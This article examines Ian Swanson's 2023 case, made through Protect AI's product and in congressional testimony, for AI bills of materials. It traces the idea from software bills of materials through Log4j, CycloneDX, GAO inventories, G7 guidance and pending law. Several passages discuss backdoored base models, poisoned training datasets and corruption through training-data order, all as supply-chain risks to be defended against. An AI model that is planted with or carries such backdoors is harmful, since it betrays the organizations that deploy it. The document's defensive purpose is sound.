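# Ian Swanson's case for AI bills of materials

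## What a bill of materials records, for software and for AI

An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable list of what goes into an AI system: its models, data and code, and details of how its developers trained the models. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), the same kind of list for an ordinary program. Ian Swanson argued in 2023, through a product and in testimony to the US Congress, that organizations should keep such lists for their AI systems and that governments should require them.

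Swanson ran DataScience.com, which Oracle bought in 2018, and then held senior machine learning posts at Oracle and Amazon Web Services. He later founded Protect AI, which secures machine learning systems, and joined Palo Alto Networks when it acquired Protect AI. He is now its vice president of AI security products, according to Palo Alto Networks' profile *Ian Swanson*. Both firms sell AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal.

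### SBOMs and the Log4j flaw

Most programs consist largely of components that other people wrote, and many of those components depend on others. An SBOM lists the name, version and supplier of each component and records which depends on which. Ecma International's *Overview* of the CycloneDX format repeats the definition from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: "a formal, machine-readable inventory of software components and dependencies". Ideally, the inventory includes both the components a developer chose and the ones those components depend on.

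The list is useful when somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, because every organization then has to work out whether it runs that component, and where.

In December 2021 many organizations could not tell where they used Log4j, a free piece of Java software that records what a program is doing. Developers had built it into thousands of other packages. On November 24 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud had reported a serious flaw in a feature that the project accepted in 2013, and another party made the flaw public before the project released a fix. The flaw was easy to exploit and gave an attacker extensive control of the machine. Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, describes companies scrambling to find it. One federal cabinet department spent 33,000 hours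 on its response.

With good SBOMs, a security team could have searched them for the component name and vulnerable versions given in the public notice, then followed the dependency links from each match up to the product that contains Log4j. The team would also have needed an inventory of which machines run which products, because an SBOM doesn't record where a product is installed. Finally, it would have checked whether the flaw mattered in that product. As Ecma International points out, a product can contain a vulnerable component and still not be open to attack, for instance because it never calls the faulty code.

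The Cyber Safety Review Board, in its official inquiry into Log4j, wrote that SBOMs "theoretically" should help organizations find vulnerable copies of the software. It spoke to groups representing organizations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy that way. The Board blamed the documents, in which suppliers filled in the fields differently and version information was often missing. This variation made automatic searching hard. The missing version numbers were a serious gap because the project issued several upgrades in succession as researchers found more flaws, and each upgrade changed the set of versions to look for. People who recommend SBOMs still often present their usefulness in such cases as settled. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025), for example, holds that Log4j demonstrated their importance, since organizations with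 an SBOM could quickly find out whether they had the vulnerable version.

The Board wrote in July 2022, when few organizations had SBOMs, so its finding is weak evidence against them. It also found that the organizations that responded best already knew where they used Log4j and had mature processes for managing their systems. It recommended both better SBOM tools and accurate inventories of machines and applications. Log4j is therefore stronger evidence that organizations need an inventory than that the inventory should be an SBOM.

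### SolarWinds and Executive Order 14028

US policy on SBOMs is older than the Log4j flaw. It followed an attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software many organizations use to manage their networks. The attack came to light in December 2020. The attackers hid a backdoor in Orion, which SolarWinds delivered to customers in ordinary updates. They had access to SolarWinds' systems for about 14 months, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and their malware lay dormant for 14 days before it ran any code. It then let them move through a customer's network and install further tools. The Atlantic Council, in *Cybersecurity Technology & Innovation*, describes a general pattern in which attackers go after a supplier that is easier to breach than the final target, and the distance between the two can delay detection for months.

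President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, on improving the nation's cybersecurity, on May 12, 2021. The order compared an SBOM to the list of ingredients on food packaging, a passage included in MaisonBisson's *Software supply chain security, SBOMs, and Biden's cybersecurity executive order*. Its practices for software suppliers included giving the purchaser an SBOM for each product, directly or on a public website; Tidelift's *cybersecurity executive order* page reproduces the clause. The order also called for federal contract language that would hold suppliers to the new requirements, so a company that wanted government business had a reason to produce SBOMs even if its other customers didn't want them.

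An SBOM would probably not have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor. The attackers put it inside the company's own product, and a list of components does not include code that the supplier does not know about. Once somebody else had reported the backdoor, a customer could have learned from a good inventory that it ran Orion, and which version.

### What a list of code packages leaves out

Suppose two banks score card payments for fraud with the same program, built on the same library versions. One trained its model on accurate records, and the other on records in which a contractor had marked thousands of fraudulent payments as legitimate. The two systems will behave differently, but their SBOMs could be identical.

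The difference is the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does with an input. The code around them can be very short. In *Securing the Digital Commons*, his testimony to two House subcommittees, Andrew Lohn (2022) gave the example of Google Translate, which improved in 2016 while shrinking from 500,000 lines of code to 500. A security team would learn very little about the translations from a list of the packages behind those 500 lines.

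Training data shapes the weights, so an attacker who can alter the data can alter the model. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out that a poisoned dataset can introduce weaknesses that an analysis of software dependencies alone will not detect. Most developers also download a base model that someone else trained and tune it on their own data. They have many to choose from. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Lohn warned the subcommittees that there is no good way to tell whether a downloaded model has a backdoor, and that a backdoor can survive when a developer adapts the model to a new task. The identity of the base model therefore still matters after tuning.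 Training settings, such as how many times the model passes over the data, matter mostly to anyone who wants to rebuild the model and check that the result matches.

Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, says an SBOM for an AI system may omit training data, pre-trained models, weights and configurations. *TAIBOM* (2025) rejects the opposing view that AI is one more category of software and existing SBOM rules can cover it. That view is partly right, because AI systems run on ordinary libraries with ordinary flaws, and Lohn noted that attackers could have exploited some of the code that developers use to build AI systems. But existing rules can cover AI only if an SBOM has a place to record models and datasets, and before 2023 the main formats had no proper place for either.

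### A model entry in CycloneDX

CycloneDX is an open format for bills of materials, maintained under the OWASP Foundation, a nonprofit that works on software security. Version 1.5 added support for machine learning in June 2023. OWASP's *How CycloneDX v1.5 Increases Trust and Transparency in More Industries* (2023) carries the date June 23, while the project's release history, in a copy at Ecosyste.ms, has June 26. (SPDX, the other widely used format, has since gained AI and dataset profiles of its own.)

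CycloneDX 1.5 uses the same kind of document for AI as for other software. It has component types for machine learning models and data alongside the existing types for libraries, applications and devices, so one file can describe a model and the software around it. A model's entry should also include a model card, a structured description of its training, performance, intended uses and known limits. Developers already published model cards as separate documents for people to read. According to Erfan and colleagues, a model card mainly documents how a model behaves and what it is for, while an AI-BOM puts supply-chain information into a form that software can search.

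The table shows an invented entry for a bank's fraud-detection model. The fields come from the 1.5 specification.

| Field | Invented entry | What a defender can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Type, name, version | Machine learning model; card-fraud-scorer; 3.2 | Which products contain this model, and in which version |
| Supplier | The bank's payments analytics team | Whom to call when something goes wrong |
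| Hash (a fingerprint computed from the file) | SHA-256 value beginning 7c41e0 | Whether the file on the server is the one the team approved |
| Pedigree: ancestors | txn-encoder-base 1.4, from a public model site, with its own hash | Whether the model descends from a base model that someone has since reported as unsafe |
| Model card: approach, task, architecture | Supervised learning; classification; transformer | What kind of model it is, and so which attacks and tests are relevant |
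| Model card: datasets | card-payments-2021-22; storage address; contains cardholder postcodes; owner, payments risk office | Which models to retrain if the data proves corrupt, and what personal data is at stake |
| Model card: performance metrics | Catches 91% of fraud in online purchases | What normal performance looks like, so that a sudden drop stands out |
| Model card: technical limitations | Untested on accounts less than 30 days old | Where fraud is most likely to slip through |
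| Model card: properties | Learning rate 0.0001; four passes over the data | Whether a second training run used the same settings |
| Formulation | Training workflow of May 2, 2023, with commands, inputs and outputs | Which step of the training pipeline to examine after a break-in |
| Dependencies | PyTorch 2.0.0 | Whether a flaw in an ordinary library reaches the model |

CycloneDX 1.5 has no dedicated field for a setting such as the learning rate. Such settings go into a general list of names and values, and CycloneDX has a registered property name for the parameters used to configure a model.

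Suppose a researcher now reports a backdoor in txn-encoder-base 1.4. The bank's security team searches the ancestors listed in its AI-BOMs for that name and hash, and finds card-fraud-scorer and any models other departments tuned from the same base. The dependency links then lead to the payment service that uses card-fraud-scorer. The search works as it did for Log4j, with a base model in place of a logging library. An SBOM that covered only code packages would have listed PyTorch and the payment service, but nothing in it would have marked either as a concern.

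The search depends on the researcher's report. A hash can show that nobody has changed a file since the team recorded it, but a file that already contained a backdoor then will still match. Similarly, the entry names the dataset, but somebody still has to discover that its records are wrong. The Log4j vulnerability came with a public notice and a standard identifier to search for. Unless defenders receive discoveries about models and datasets in a similar form, they will have little to check the ancestor and dataset fields against.

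The entry is also much fuller than the specification requires. The schema requires only a type and a name for each component, and whoever writes a bill of materials can mark its list of parts or dependencies as incomplete or unknown. Erfan and colleagues took the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads and ran an OWASP tool that builds an AI-BOM from whatever each model's page contains. Every resulting document had the required structure, but the fields particular to AI, including those for limitations and safety risks, were often thin or empty. Since the tool could use only what publishers had made public, the result is weak evidence of how well a bank could document its own model, but good evidence of what it would know about a base model it had downloaded. Commercial models can be worse. Ngo writes that the customer of a closed model may get only the vendor's name, a version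 number and a file hash.

### An earlier proposal to Congress

Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), linked bills of materials to AI before Congress on May 11, 2022, the year before Swanson testified. He suggested that Congress ask organizations across the government for "a prioritized list of AI systems and the resources used to build them". He added that such a list might be easier to create and maintain if those organizations had an incentive to collect an SBOM for the software that the government buys or builds.

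Lohn asked for less than Swanson did. He wanted the list of AI systems and saw the ordinary SBOM as a convenient way to compile it. He did not ask for a new kind of document with fields for models and data, and he spoke of incentives where Swanson wanted a requirement. Still, he worked at a university research center with no such product to sell, and the case for an AI-BOM rests on the risk he described, that developers assemble AI systems from shared data, models and code they cannot easily inspect. He also recommended providing trusted versions of widely shared AI resources, funding security audits that attract few volunteers, and including AI specialists on the government's teams of defensive hackers.

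## Swanson's case in 2023, in a product and before Congress

Swanson was selling AI-BOMs before he asked Congress to require them. In July 2023 his company, Protect AI, announced $35 million in new investment and a platform called AI Radar, which produces what the company called a machine learning bill of materials (MLBOM). In December he told a House subcommittee that the government should help create a standard for MLBOMs and require their use.

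### AI Radar

AI Radar generates an MLBOM and updates it automatically, according to Protect AI. The MLBOM tracks the components and dependencies of a machine learning system in time-stamped records that nobody can alter. When someone breaks the customer's security policies, the records show who did it, what they changed, and when. The platform also runs security checks on the training pipeline and scans models for malicious code.

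The saved history matters because companies retrain their models. Suppose the bank in the earlier example retrains its fraud model on the first of every month. Each time the pipeline runs, AI Radar records details of the data, model artifacts and code in a new version of the MLBOM. In September an analyst discovers that a contractor mislabeled a file of disputed payments. The file entered the training data on April 20, and a colleague happened to replace it on July 10.

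The analyst searches the saved MLBOMs for the file's hash and finds it in the model versions from May, June and July. The bank's main payment service runs the September version, but its mobile app still runs the June version. The bank can withdraw the June version and recheck the payments that the three versions approved. An MLBOM for the September model alone would not have listed the bad file.

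The search gets harder if the bank starts each month's training from the previous month's weights. The August and September versions then inherit whatever the model learned from the bad file, even though the file is no longer in their training data. The analyst has to search for the hash and also trace which earlier version each model was trained from. If a data scientist trained another model on a laptop, outside any pipeline that AI Radar monitors, the search will miss it.

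### The testimony of December 12, 2023

The subcommittee wanted advice on how CISA and its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), should carry out the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed six weeks earlier. The other witnesses came from IBM, Hitachi Vantara and the security company SentinelOne. The transcript is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

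Swanson began by asking the members to imagine a cake in front of them, with no idea who had baked it, what was in it or what recipe the baker had followed. He said they would "likely not" eat a slice, and that AI systems deserved the same caution. His analogy adds a recipe and a baker to the food label comparison in Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order. The recipe stands for the training process, and the baker for the people who ran it. The comparison is weak because a label helps people with a nut allergy only if they know what nuts do to them, and nobody can tell from a list of datasets how a model will behave.

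He then asked whether any business or agency could produce a complete inventory of its models if the committee requested one, and at the hearing he again answered "likely not." Swanson (2023) specified in *Testimony of Ian Swanson* that the inventory would cover every machine learning model in use, whether it was in experimentation, training or deployment, the data it processed, and the employees and contractors involved. He estimated from his own experience that millions of models were running across the country, in jobs such as detecting bank fraud and monitoring energy infrastructure.

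Swanson next argued that organizations build these models in many separate teams that rely on the same open-source parts, so one compromised part could do damage in many places. In writing, he cited a 2023 study by the software company Synopsys as finding that nearly 80% of AI, analytics and big data systems use open-source software. Under questioning, he said the study had found that 80% of the components in AI are open source. These claims differ, since a system with a single open-source library would count toward the first figure. Either would support the modest point that AI developers share a great deal of code.

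Swanson feared that this sharing could lead to a "SolarWinds" moment for machine learning. He proposed that both the makers and the users of AI "should be required to see, know, and manage their AI risk". Seeing the risk meant having systems that make an organization's models and pipelines visible. Knowing it meant finding where the threats lie, and for this he wrote that organizations must create MLBOMs, then scan their models and tools and fix the flaws. Managing it meant having written policies, a process for responding to incidents, and human checks.

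His first formal recommendation was an MLBOM standard, created with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and guidelines. He argued that an ordinary SBOM does not adequately cover the data, algorithms and training processes particular to AI. He also recommended investing in the security of open-source AI software, including by rewarding people who find flaws, and continuing to consult startups as well as large technology companies.

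Swanson said any policy had to be realistic and enforceable, and should not confine innovation to large AI companies. But he did not say who would enforce an MLBOM requirement, or whether it would cover every model or only those in important systems. The requirement's scope would largely determine its cost for an organization with thousands of small models.

### Questions from the subcommittee

Morgan Luttrell, a representative from Texas, asked how the federal government could support industry when AI moves so fast. Swanson said the simplest things should come first: "we need to use and require a Machine Learning Bill of Materials". Luttrell doubted that anyone could handle that much data. Swanson said it was possible and necessary, and that software from his company "and others" could index models and create the documents.

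Luttrell then asked how this would reach "Rosie's Flower Shop in Magnolia, Texas". Swanson conceded that small businesses were a challenge and said "we're going to have to work on that". A few minutes later, Alex Stamos of SentinelOne gave a more practical answer, though he was talking about security in general. He said small firms cannot defend themselves alone and should move to cloud services whose providers can spread the cost of a security team over many customers. By the same logic, a flower shop's software supplier would have to keep an MLBOM and act on it, and the shop would never read it.

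Garbarino asked Swanson about the AI safety and security board that DHS was about to set up. Swanson wanted members who understood how AI differs from other software, and he wanted the board to start by taking an inventory of models, with their provenance and lineage. He said no one could secure the models until that was done.

After the hearing the chairman sent Swanson written questions, including one on how CISA should help protect critical infrastructure against malicious use of small and open-source models. According to the printed record, no answers from him had arrived by publication.

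### Could anyone produce the inventory?

On the day of the hearing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review directly relevant to Swanson's question. GAO checked the lists of AI uses that civilian agencies had compiled under a 2020 executive order. Twenty agencies had reported 1,241 uses. Five gave full information about every entry, and the lists from the other 15 had gaps or errors.

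Some of the errors were basic. Agencies left out the life-cycle stage of 346 uses, and Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" in that field for some of its own. The State Department listed 15 uses that it later decided were not AI. Four agencies entered some uses twice.

These agencies had a much easier task than the one Swanson described. The required fields covered identifying details, a contact, a summary, the life-cycle stage, and whether the public could see the entry, but not the models or datasets behind each use. The review therefore supports Swanson strongly on federal agencies, and it comes from auditors who had no product to sell. It did not examine businesses or the Defense Department, although GAO had reported in 2022 that Defense had no high-level plan for fixing the limitations of its AI inventory.

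It is weaker evidence that the MLBOM would fix the problem. Agencies blamed staff mistakes, different readings of the instructions, and a template that lacked the options they needed. If staff had to fill in a longer form by hand, they would probably make more of these errors. Software that collects the details automatically, as AI Radar was meant to do, could avoid some of them, but it could not settle whether a borderline system counts as AI. DHS tried again with its 2023 inventory, which it submitted to GAO in March 2024, but GAO found that gaps remained.

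The White House Office of Management and Budget still requires agencies to list their AI uses every year, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The latest list has 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The size of the 2024 list is uncertain. Government Executive reports growth of 105% from 1,757 uses that year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69%, which implies a 2024 total of more than 2,100.

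The new list is longer, but Brookings found that most entries still give no details about how agencies built their systems, and that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lack some of the required information about managing risk. Some agencies do not give each use a permanent identifier, so nobody can reliably track those uses from year to year. OMB has also stopped asking whether documentation of a model's training is available, the news site FedScoop reported, although it now asks for the vendor's name.

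One Brookings finding supports Swanson's wish to put the duty on makers as well as users. Contractors had worked on 72% of the fully deployed uses that had development details. An agency cannot list the parts of a contractor-built system unless the contractor supplies the information.

Agencies that struggle with the simpler list are unlikely to have the detailed one ready, so "likely not" was a reasonable answer for the federal government in 2023 and probably still is. But OMB does not ask for a list of components, and an agency may keep better records than it submits. For businesses, the evidence is mostly Swanson's own statements. Protect AI said when it launched AI Radar that even the most advanced companies keep no detailed inventory of their machine learning systems, but cited no survey.

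### The SolarWinds comparison

The danger Swanson described is real. An attacker who compromises one popular AI component could reach many of the organizations that build on it, as the SolarWinds attackers reached customers through a trusted update. But an MLBOM would not detect such an attack, just as an SBOM would not have exposed the backdoor in Orion.

If an attacker broke into the group that publishes a popular base model and planted a backdoor in the next release, the bank's MLBOM would record that release accurately but would not show the backdoor.

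The publisher's own records might do more. If the publisher logs everything that goes into each training run and compares the log with what its staff approved, an unexplained file or an altered script could stand out. AI Radar's record of who changed what, and when, is closer to this than an ordinary SBOM. But somebody would have to investigate the discrepancy, and the log would have to be kept out of attackers' reach, even if they had months of access, as they did at SolarWinds.

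Once someone has exposed the backdoor, the bank can use its MLBOMs to trace the affected models, as in the earlier example of a bad base model. That would shorten the response, but not the time before the attacker is noticed. In the SolarWinds case, the attacker went unnoticed for months, which was a large part of the harm.

In his testimony, Swanson asked for scanning as well as an MLBOM, so he did not rely on the list alone to find threats. But in a post that Protect AI published on the day of the hearing, he blurred the difference between the two, writing that organizations "will also know where the risks are via this ML-BOM". The list would tell organizations where their models are, but to learn which ones are dangerous they would have to test them or hear from someone who had.

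Swanson gave a better account of this to Carlos Gimenez, a representative from Florida who was worried about attacks on infrastructure. He described an energy company that uses models to predict failures in pump seals and valves, and an attacker who manipulates the models so that they dismiss warnings about pressure. He proposed to record which models run in which infrastructure and then "go and stress test" them. In that account, testers use the inventory to locate the models and then find weaknesses by testing them.

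### A new standard or an extension of the SBOM

Before Swanson spoke, the subcommittee's leaders had signaled that they preferred to build on what already existed. Garbarino said that AI is software at its core and that CISA should work it into existing efforts "rather than creating entirely new ones unique to AI". Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat, was pleased that CISA's plan brought AI into the agency's existing work on SBOMs and secure design.

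Two of the other witnesses took a similar view. Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM said CISA should speed up its existing efforts rather than start over, though she also wanted it to know which applications use AI. Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara warned against duplicate requirements and welcomed CISA's plans for SBOM tools. In written answers after the hearing, he added that developers should track where their training data came from and how people had changed it. Both witnesses' companies sell AI products or services, so they had their own interests. Both agreed with Swanson on much of the information organizations need, but neither asked for a separate standard for it.

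Swanson in effect replied that AI "is not just code". He told Troy Carter, a representative from Louisiana, that it also consists of data and a complex training pipeline, and that securing it takes different tools. That is a good reason to record more about AI than an SBOM records about ordinary software, but the extra information can go in the same document. Keeping it there also helps security teams, because a team that finds a bad model needs to trace it to the ordinary software that uses it.

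A format for doing this already existed. CycloneDX had added support for machine learning models six months before the hearing, though Swanson did not mention it in his written testimony. However, the format required little information in each entry. NIST could have specified which fields a supplier must fill in for a model and how to identify datasets consistently. That would have met most of Swanson's request and fitted the approach that Garbarino and Swalwell preferred.

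### Swanson's commercial interest

Swanson testified as Protect AI's chief executive and told Luttrell that his company made the software, so he disclosed his commercial interest, which was substantial. When Protect AI raised its $35 million, the lead investor said that none of the largest security vendors offered a solution and that the company could win "a lion's share of this new market category". AI Radar was already on sale, and a federal requirement would have made an optional purchase legally necessary for many customers.

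All three of his recommendations suited the company. It sold a product that made MLBOMs. It also ran huntr, a program that rewards people for finding flaws in open-source AI software, and he asked Congress to support more programs of that kind. He asked the government to keep listening to startups, and the company was one. The phrase "see, know, and manage" came from the AI Radar announcement, where it described what customers could do with the product. In a post on the day of the hearing, Swanson wrote about the need for an MLBOM and then presented Radar as a way to create one.

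This is a good reason to question Swanson's priorities and to discount the claims that rest on his word alone, such as that millions of models are in use and that software could document them all. Someone who sells inventories is likely to think that an inventory should come first, whereas Lohn, who had no such product, had treated a list of AI systems as one measure among several.

Swanson's commercial interest does not weaken GAO's findings, or the reasoning that a team must find a faulty model before replacing it. A standard written with NIST would not have belonged to Protect AI either, since competitors could have built products to meet it. But Swanson's case lacked evidence that MLBOMs work in practice. Protect AI launched AI Radar with praise from an investor and the head of a technology company, but without an example of a customer who had used it to trace a bad dataset or model.

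## Standards and government work on AI bills of materials since 2023

In December 2023 Swanson asked for an AI-BOM standard, made with NIST, and a rule requiring organizations to use it. By mid-2026 the United States had neither. It had joined its G7 partners in publishing a voluntary list of what an AI-BOM should contain, and two open formats could hold the information. But Allan Friedman and Nick Leiserson wrote in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) that there was still no broad agreement on the minimum an organization should record. Both support AI-BOMs. Friedman led the government's SBOM work at the Commerce Department and then at CISA, and now advises the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank where Leiserson runs policy.

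In August 2023, before Swanson testified, CISA wrote that SBOMs should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data, as Friedman and Leiserson note. CISA's approach was to add this information to an existing type of document, whereas Swanson wanted a separate standard for MLBOMs. Most later work has followed CISA's approach.

### The Army's Project Linchpin

Project Linchpin is the US Army's program for developing AI models and delivering them to intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. The Army asked companies how to produce AI-BOMs for these models automatically. The security firm Trail of Bits replied in February 2024, and Trail of Bits' *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* describes the three parts of the proposed document:

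- an SBOM of the components used to build and validate the model
- a description of the model's properties, architecture, training data, settings and intended use
- a record of where the training data came from and how people derived it

Trail of Bits supported the idea but objected that a fixed list cannot capture some of what happens during training. For instance, an attacker who controls the order of a model's training data may be able to corrupt the model, but the corrupted model could have the same list of files as one trained in a normal order.

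The firm therefore recommended checking the data and the training environment as well. It also wanted the AI-BOM to describe how people labeled the data, which would have helped the bank in the earlier example trace its mislabeled payments to the contractor. But defenders had no robust database of AI flaws to check an AI-BOM against, and Trail of Bits thought practical tools for tracing data lineage automatically were "still years away".

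The Army was still gathering ideas at this stage, and it is unclear whether it later adopted, changed or dropped the AI-BOM. Linchpin therefore shows early military interest in the document, but not that it worked.

### SPDX 3.0 and the CISA working group

SPDX, the Linux Foundation's format, added AI and dataset profiles in version 3.0, released in April 2024. A profile is a set of fields for one purpose that a supplier can add to the format's common core.

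SPDX gives each dataset its own entry, with fields for how the data was collected, its known biases and whether it includes sensitive personal information, while CycloneDX relies mainly on the model card. In SPDX, a link marked "trained on" or "tested on" connects the model to the dataset. A bank that trained five models on one file of payments could describe the file once and link all five models to it. CycloneDX can also point to a separate dataset entry, so a security team could run much the same search in either format. The formats differ more in their other fields. SPDX has fields for a safety risk rating and for autonomy, while CycloneDX 1.5 has fields for fairness assessments and performance tradeoffs.

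Friedman and Leiserson credit both formats with significant progress. But a format only provides fields for information, and someone still has to decide which fields a supplier should fill in, and how. Friedman told CyberScoop that he feared a "fire, ready, aim" situation in which everyone produced AI-BOMs slightly differently.

A community working group that met through CISA's SBOM program produced a report on use cases for AI-BOMs. Helen Oakley of the software company SAP co-led the group, according to SC Media's *Building AI BOMs*. The report can help people decide what to record in an AI-BOM, but it does not require suppliers to record it.

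### The G7 minimum elements

On May 12, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with its G7 partners on SBOMs for AI, the closest thing to the standard Swanson wanted. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) developed the guidance between August 2025 and February 2026, with Italy and Germany leading the work. NIST was not among the publishing agencies, but the guidance refers readers to NIST on technical matters such as digital signatures.

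The working group calls its fields "minimum elements" but states that they "are not mandatory" and do not create requirements or standards. It suggests that an AI-BOM include all of them, in addition to the minimum elements for any SBOM. They fall into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements |
|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | The SBOM's author, version, signature and timestamp; name and version of its data format; name and version of the tool that made it; stage of development at which the author made it; dependency relationships |
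| System (9) | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area |
| Models (13) | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, model properties, input and output properties, training properties, license, external references |
| Datasets (10) | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationships, license |
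| Infrastructure (2) | Software needed to run the system; link to a list of its hardware |
| Security (4) | Security controls, compliance with security standards, link to the producer's security policy, links to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance (2) | Security metrics; operational measures such as uptime |

These lists add up to 50 elements, though Friedman and Leiserson count 48. They cover most of what the bank needed in the earlier examples. But for some elements, such as training properties, the working group suggests a link to documentation. A security team can read one linked model card but cannot easily search hundreds of them for a particular training method.

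Friedman and Leiserson object that minimum elements should be required. The Commerce Department's original SBOM minimum elements, published in 2021, listed what an SBOM needed to serve its purpose, and the two argue that an optional list cannot do the same. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for organizations to fill in consistently. Inconsistent entries are a serious problem in a document that software is supposed to search, as the Log4j response had already shown with SBOMs.

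Friedman and Leiserson propose starting with a shorter list of 21 fields, mostly names, versions, suppliers, licenses, hashes and lineage. A group that included AI developers, customers and researchers would help officials settle the final list within 540 days, and government contracts would require it 180 days later. They admit that four of their own dataset fields (origin, lineage, country of origin and processing history) are not yet ready for broad standardization.

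The G7 working group described its text as a first step and left it open to revision. The group considered asking how autonomously a system makes decisions, which would help show how much damage a compromise could do. It did not make this a separate element, noting that countries might address it through safety rules instead.

In July 2026, CISA and agencies from other countries updated the general list in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new list applies to all software, including software in AI systems, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), one of the partners, explains that AI systems may need additional elements.

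### What the law requires

US federal purchasing policy has moved away from what Swanson wanted. According to the summary of a February 2026 radio program in ivy.fm's *Podcasts about sboms*, the White House Office of Management and Budget has rescinded Biden-era software security requirements and now lets agencies decide whether to ask vendors for SBOMs. An agency that wants an AI-BOM can still ask for one in a contract.

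Defense law is stricter about AI security in general. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025, gave the Defense Department 180 days to write a security policy for its AI systems. The policy must address tampering with models, malicious model files and supply chain attacks, but the section does not mention bills of materials. Section 1513 requires the department to write a security framework for the AI it buys and then add it to its contracting rules and contractor certification program, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework could require AI-BOMs, but contractors won't have to follow it until it is in those rules.

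In June 2026, Janelle Bynum, a representative from Oregon, offered the proposal closest to Swanson's as an amendment to the defense bill for 2027. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026) would bar the Defense Department from awarding or renewing a contract for goods or services that use AI unless the contractor submits an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The contractor would also have to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request.

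The 12 fields that Bynum's amendment requires for each dataset match those in Friedman and Leiserson's model legislation, in the same order, so her text very probably draws on theirs. They had advised against fixing specific fields in law because the technology changes quickly, but the amendment fixes these 12. It also adds many more, including the permissions of AI agents, the processors a system runs on, and a record of who changed each component, when and why, so a contractor selling even one simple forecasting tool would have a lot to document.

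The House Rules Committee set a structured rule for the defense bill, so members could offer only the amendments the committee had approved. It is unclear whether Bynum's was among them. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress had not yet agreed on a final text.

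The European Union has a firmer SBOM requirement, which takes effect on December 11, 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act will then require makers of hardware and software products to draw up a machine-readable SBOM covering at least each product's top-level dependencies. They will not have to publish it, and the Act does not specify fields for models or training data. In RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), Friedman said that SBOMs are "kind of my fault", and the program's summary describes the Act as about to make the subject "everybody's problem".

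The EU's AI Act covers more of the information in an AI-BOM. It requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems, including their architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and testing. Friedman and Leiserson point out that the Act does not specifically require an AI-BOM. A developer could meet the requirement with a long written report that software cannot readily search. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says the G7 elements could help companies prepare some of this documentation. In June, it described the Act's parallel duties as binding "once in effect".

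### Protect AI's part in the standards work

There is no evidence that Swanson or Protect AI shaped this work. Neither the G7 text nor Friedman and Leiserson's history of it mentions them. CycloneDX's support for machine learning came before AI Radar, and CISA's statement about models and data came before Swanson's testimony. Protect AI's staff may have joined open meetings or commented on drafts, but without a record of that, the later work shows only that other people reached similar conclusions.

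### Objections to AI-BOMs

Many of the largest AI developers will not disclose their training data, which they treat as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson concede that the data's origin and lineage will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would have the AI-BOM mark these gaps so that buyers can see them and press for more information. A buyer could also ask for a specific assurance without seeing the data, for instance that the developer collected it under strict privacy law.

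This would help with concerns that a buyer can specify in advance, but less when someone discovers that a dataset is poisoned. The bank's AI-BOM would show "unknown" beside the vendor's model, and the bank would have to ask the vendor and trust the answer.

Erfan and colleagues found that public documentation on Hugging Face doesn't fill the gap either. A complete AI-BOM can also be wrong. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, ran three pilot studies while developing a way to produce evidence about a model's security. They write that model cards, SBOMs and similar documents rarely provide evidence that software can verify.

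Models lack stable identifiers. Developers reuse and abbreviate model names, so a search by name can miss a model or find the wrong one. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group suggests listing every identifier a model has, along with a hash of its file. The hash identifies an exact copy, but it changes if someone tunes the model or saves it in another format. Anyone trying to identify the model then has to rely on its lineage, the record of which models it was derived from. Friedman and Leiserson warn that lineage is hard to document when developers merge several models or retrain one extensively.

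A customer who uses a model only through a vendor's online service has no file to hash. The vendor would have to supply an identifier and change it with each update. Datasets are also hard to identify by hash, because some are very large and others change constantly.

Some facts exist only during training. Trail of Bits' example of training order shows that nobody can reconstruct a full history from the finished model. The best reply is to record such facts as training happens, which is how AI Radar was meant to work. Software in the training pipeline could log the order of the data along with the files. The G7 list also includes the stage at which the author made the document, so a reader can tell whether it was made during development or assembled afterward.

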